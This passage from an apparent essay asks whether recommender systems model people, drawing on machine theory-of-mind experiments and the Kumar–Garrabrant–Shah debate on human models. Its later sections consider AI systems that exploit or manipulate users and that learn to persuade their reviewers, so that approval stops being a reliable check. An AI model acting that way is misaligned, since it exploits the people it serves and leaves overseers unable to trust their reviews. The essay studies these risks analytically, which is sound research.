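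Researchers can test this by training a model on an ordinary log and evaluating it on items shown at random. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) did this with KuaiRand, which contains both kinds of data from the same short-video platform. The version of its method that simulated random exposures did better on this test than the other version. The paper takes this as a sign that simulating random exposures helps reduce the influence of earlier recommendation policies.

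Page design can have the same effect. *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (2020) tested models that predict users' clicks on a search engine during radical experiments, such as a new page layout. Combining ordinary traffic with randomised traffic reduced the bias in predicted click rates. A model trained on traffic from the experiments still did better, so part of what the other models had learned was specific to the old page.

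Live launches provide some evidence in the other direction. When a platform adds a new user embedding to its ranker, the ranker recommends different items, and the companies usually publish the cases in which engagement went up. The predictions must therefore hold up reasonably well when the recommendations change a little. But platforms retrain their models continually, so a model that was wrong about the new recommendations would soon have the data needed to correct it, just as daily updates would correct a tide table after a breakwater was built.

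### Does the system represent how people change?

A user model could predict change in two ways. It might learn only typical sequences of behaviour, such as that people who buy prams tend to buy toddlers' shoes a year later. Or it might learn the effects of the system's own choices, such as that showing someone a month of cookery videos makes them keener on cooking. A recommender would need to know these effects to plan a change in someone's taste.

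Sequence models can learn the first kind from ordinary logs. The only clear example of the second kind described so far is a transformer that Carroll and colleagues trained to infer the changing preferences of simulated users. YouTube's TokenMinds learns to predict only the next day's viewing. Kozaczuk and colleagues studied embeddings at single moments and left open how a person's behavioural modes change over time, though they suggest a change could signal a new preference or new circumstances.

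A deployed recommender may still contain some information about how exposure affects people. If its training data include both what each person saw and what they did next, it could in principle learn the effect of exposure, but that effect is mixed up with everything else going on in the person's life. Nobody outside the companies has been able to check whether deployed recommenders contain this information.

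### A network that learned about agents by predicting them

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network that learned vectors for agents much as a recommender learns vectors for users. The agents were simple programs that moved around an 11 by 11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had its own rewards for reaching the objects and usually strongly favoured one. The network observed an agent in some mazes and had to predict what the same agent would do in a new one, without ever receiving the agent's rewards as input.

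The network has three parts. A *character net* turns the agent's past episodes into a vector, which works like a user embedding. A *mental state net* does the same for the current episode, rather like a ranker's record of recent activity. A *prediction net* combines both vectors with the current maze to predict the agent's next move, the object it will reach, and where it will spend its time.

When the character vector had only two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar vectors, even if the network was trained only to predict the next move. In another version, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for each step and so usually went to the nearest object. After one episode in which an agent went out of its way for an orange object, the network predicted that it would do so again from anywhere in the maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network's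 prediction was less certain.

So a vector trained only to predict behaviour can come to encode goals, but they aren't always easy to find. When Rabinowitz and colleagues used more complicated agents and vectors of eight numbers, they could see little structure until they added a penalty on how much information the vector could carry. Then two of the numbers represented the type of agent and two others its favourite object. The researchers also learned from the vectors that some agents explored by following the left-hand wall and others the right-hand wall. User embeddings have hundreds of numbers and usually no such penalty, so the absence of an obvious pattern in them is weak evidence that they don't encode goals.

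### Could the network tell that an agent was mistaken?

One experiment concerned false beliefs. Psychologists test children with a story in which Sally puts away an object and someone moves it while she is out of the room. A child who understands Sally's false belief expects her to look where she left it.

In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object, walked away to reach a star, and would then come back. The objects sometimes swapped places at the moment it reached the star. The agent could see only the squares around it, while the observing network received the whole grid as input. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the network correctly predicted that the agent would head back to the old location. The results were much the same even when the training data contained no swaps.

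This goes well beyond what anyone has shown for a recommender, but it isn't conclusive evidence that the network has a concept of belief. The network might have learned a simpler rule, that agents react to nearby changes and ignore distant ones. Its predictions fit that rule fairly well, because the predicted influence of a swap faded gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of the agent's view. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the understanding as implicit.

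The researchers also trained the agents to report where they thought the objects were, and trained the network to predict those reports. The reports came from the same internal state that controlled the agent's movements, but changing a report would not have changed what the agent did next. Similarly, a probe's output can accurately reflect an internal state without the system acting on that output.

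The simulated agents were an easier case than a recommender's users. The researchers could check the vectors against each agent's true goals, but nobody has a complete list of a person's goals. The mazes were random, whereas a recommender's data mostly records how people respond to things it picked for them. The agents' world was also tiny, with four objects. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes later work that extends the approach a little, including a version that infers social networks.

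Recommenders go further than Rabinowitz and colleagues' network in one respect, because they act on their users every time someone opens the app. The network only observed, and Rabinowitz and colleagues left it to future research to put such a network inside a system that acts on others.

### Was it a side effect?

Kumar and Garrabrant warn that models of humans may arise even when nobody intends to build them. In their main example, an AI system designs a public transport network for a new city. The designers want good routes, but the task is about how people travel, so it is hard to specify without information about people. They think even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them.

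Recommenders seem at first to be a clear case of user models arising as a side effect. The engineers who built the early systems wanted to predict ratings and clicks. The Netflix and MovieLens models had no field for gender, yet probes could recover some information about it from vectors of ten numbers. Similarly, a model that accurately predicts who will respond to a scam ad provides a measure of susceptibility to scams, even though no one asked for one.

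On the other hand, these systems are built to predict human behaviour. Matrix factorisation, for example, gives each person a vector to predict what that person will click. Learning about people is therefore the systems' task, and only the particular facts they learn are unplanned. Similarly, the network trained on agents' behaviour in mazes was designed with a character net, but training determined what that net represented.

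This makes recommenders an easy case, so they are weak evidence about tasks that are further from human behaviour. For example, a system that designs circuits might learn from a simulator that scores their speed and power consumption. The simulator gives a circuit the same score whoever uses it. Some information about people might enter through example circuits that engineers drew, or through the requirement that a phone should fit in a hand, but nothing in the training target rewards the system for telling one person from another. Finding that a film recommender represents gender should therefore hardly change our estimate of what a circuit-design system represents about people.

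Kumar and Garrabrant similarly write that an AI system trained in an artificially generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Evidence from recommenders supports the second half of this comparison by suggesting that a system trained to predict what people do will pick up facts about them that its designers never specified, at least where those facts affect behaviour. To test the first half, someone would have to look for information about humans in systems trained on physics, chip design or games against themselves.

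The industry's user models are also less of a side effect than they used to be. YouTube, Meta and Tencent now build large user models as standalone products for other teams to reuse, and Alipay trains its model on written descriptions of its users. The engineers may still not know which traits their vectors contain, but they intend to model the user.

### How close is modelling to manipulation?

Most of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries concern AI systems far more general than a recommender, but two apply to recommenders in some form. One is that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A system that knows what mistakes people make and how they respond to different actions has most of what it needs to exploit them, so a small error in its goals could lead it to do so.

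A recommender that predicts people's behavior needs little change to exploit or influence them. The same model that finds keen gardeners for a seed ad can find likely victims for a fake investment ad. The training target can also change from the next click to all the clicks in a month without much change to the user vectors, and the longer target can reward shifting people's tastes. But recommenders haven't been shown to start exploiting or influencing people by themselves. The field experiments found some effects on attitudes, but no sign that a system had learned to produce them because training rewarded them.

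In the later conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said he worried most about what an overseer could tell apart. An overseer might be able to look inside an AI system and see whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but it would be far harder to see whether a system thinking about people means to help them or manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight in general but agreed that it gets harder when the desired behaviour is close to manipulation.

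Recommenders illustrate this version of the argument well. An auditor who found a strong "cookery" feature in a user vector would learn that the person now watches cookery videos, but not whether the system had detected that taste or created it. But if the auditor found a detailed model of users inside a circuit-design system, they would know at once that something was odd.

### When the auditors are part of what the system has learned

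Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about checking a system's work. Suppose people review the plans for the transport network before anyone builds it. A plan that looks good probably is good if the system knows only about transport. But if the system has also learned what reviewers approve of, the plan may look good because the system fitted it to them.

A system that learns to persuade its reviewers could make their approval much less reliable. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a system's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved plans are good. If a second system produces just as many good plans but has learned to present bad ones so persuasively that reviewers approve 80% of them, only 53% of its approved plans are good, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

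Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for an exam from past papers. The more closely someone prepares for the test, the less their score reflects how well they know the subject. They accept that the problem also exists without human models, because developers keep only the versions that pass a review. But they expect it to be milder in that case, since this selection happens much less often than ordinary training steps.

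Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users which tweets they wanted to see. The answers revealed a fault in Twitter's ranking because they measured something other than the engagement the system had learned to predict. If Twitter had then trained the ranking to predict the survey answers, the survey would have become a less reliable check. It could still measure progress, but a high score might partly mean that the system had learned which posts make people give favourable answers.

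Recommenders support the claim that a measure becomes less informative once a system has trained on it. This problem is easier to remedy in a recommender than in a superhuman planner. A platform can keep some questions out of training, or ask people months later whether they are glad about what they watched. Recommenders also don't write arguments for their own rankings. They therefore provide little evidence about a system that could anticipate what its auditors will look for.

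### The cost of avoiding human models

Shah's main objection is that an AI system without human models would be hard to supervise. Many safety proposals depend on people judging how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Those judgements contain a lot of information about people, and the system will learn some of it. A developer who wants to keep that information out has to give up this kind of feedback, and might end up with a system that reasons in ways nobody understands. Shah also doubts that systems without human models could do many useful tasks, and thinks a very capable one with goals of its own might learn about people anyway.

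Garrabrant accepted that both plans had risks. He argued that the risks are of different kinds, that neither plan is clearly safe, and that researchers had neglected the plan without human models. Shah said he had not fully appreciated how much human information comes in with feedback on a system's reasoning, but he still wouldn't have put resources into Garrabrant's alternative.

The trade-off depends heavily on the task. Shah guessed that feedback on an AI system's reasoning might increase the amount of human information tenfold if the system works on physics, though he said he had made up that figure. He guessed an increase of about 1% for sales or marketing, because the task already requires so much knowledge of people.

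Ad rankers and recommenders are in that second group. Closer human supervision would teach them little new about humans, so the worry about human models is no reason to avoid it. For the same reason, we can't learn from recommenders how much of a disadvantage it would be to build a physics system without such feedback. The two men had similar views on the choice of tasks. Shah thought it worth pushing AI towards work like physics and engineering and away from work like sales and marketing, where the largest recommenders and ad rankers already operate.
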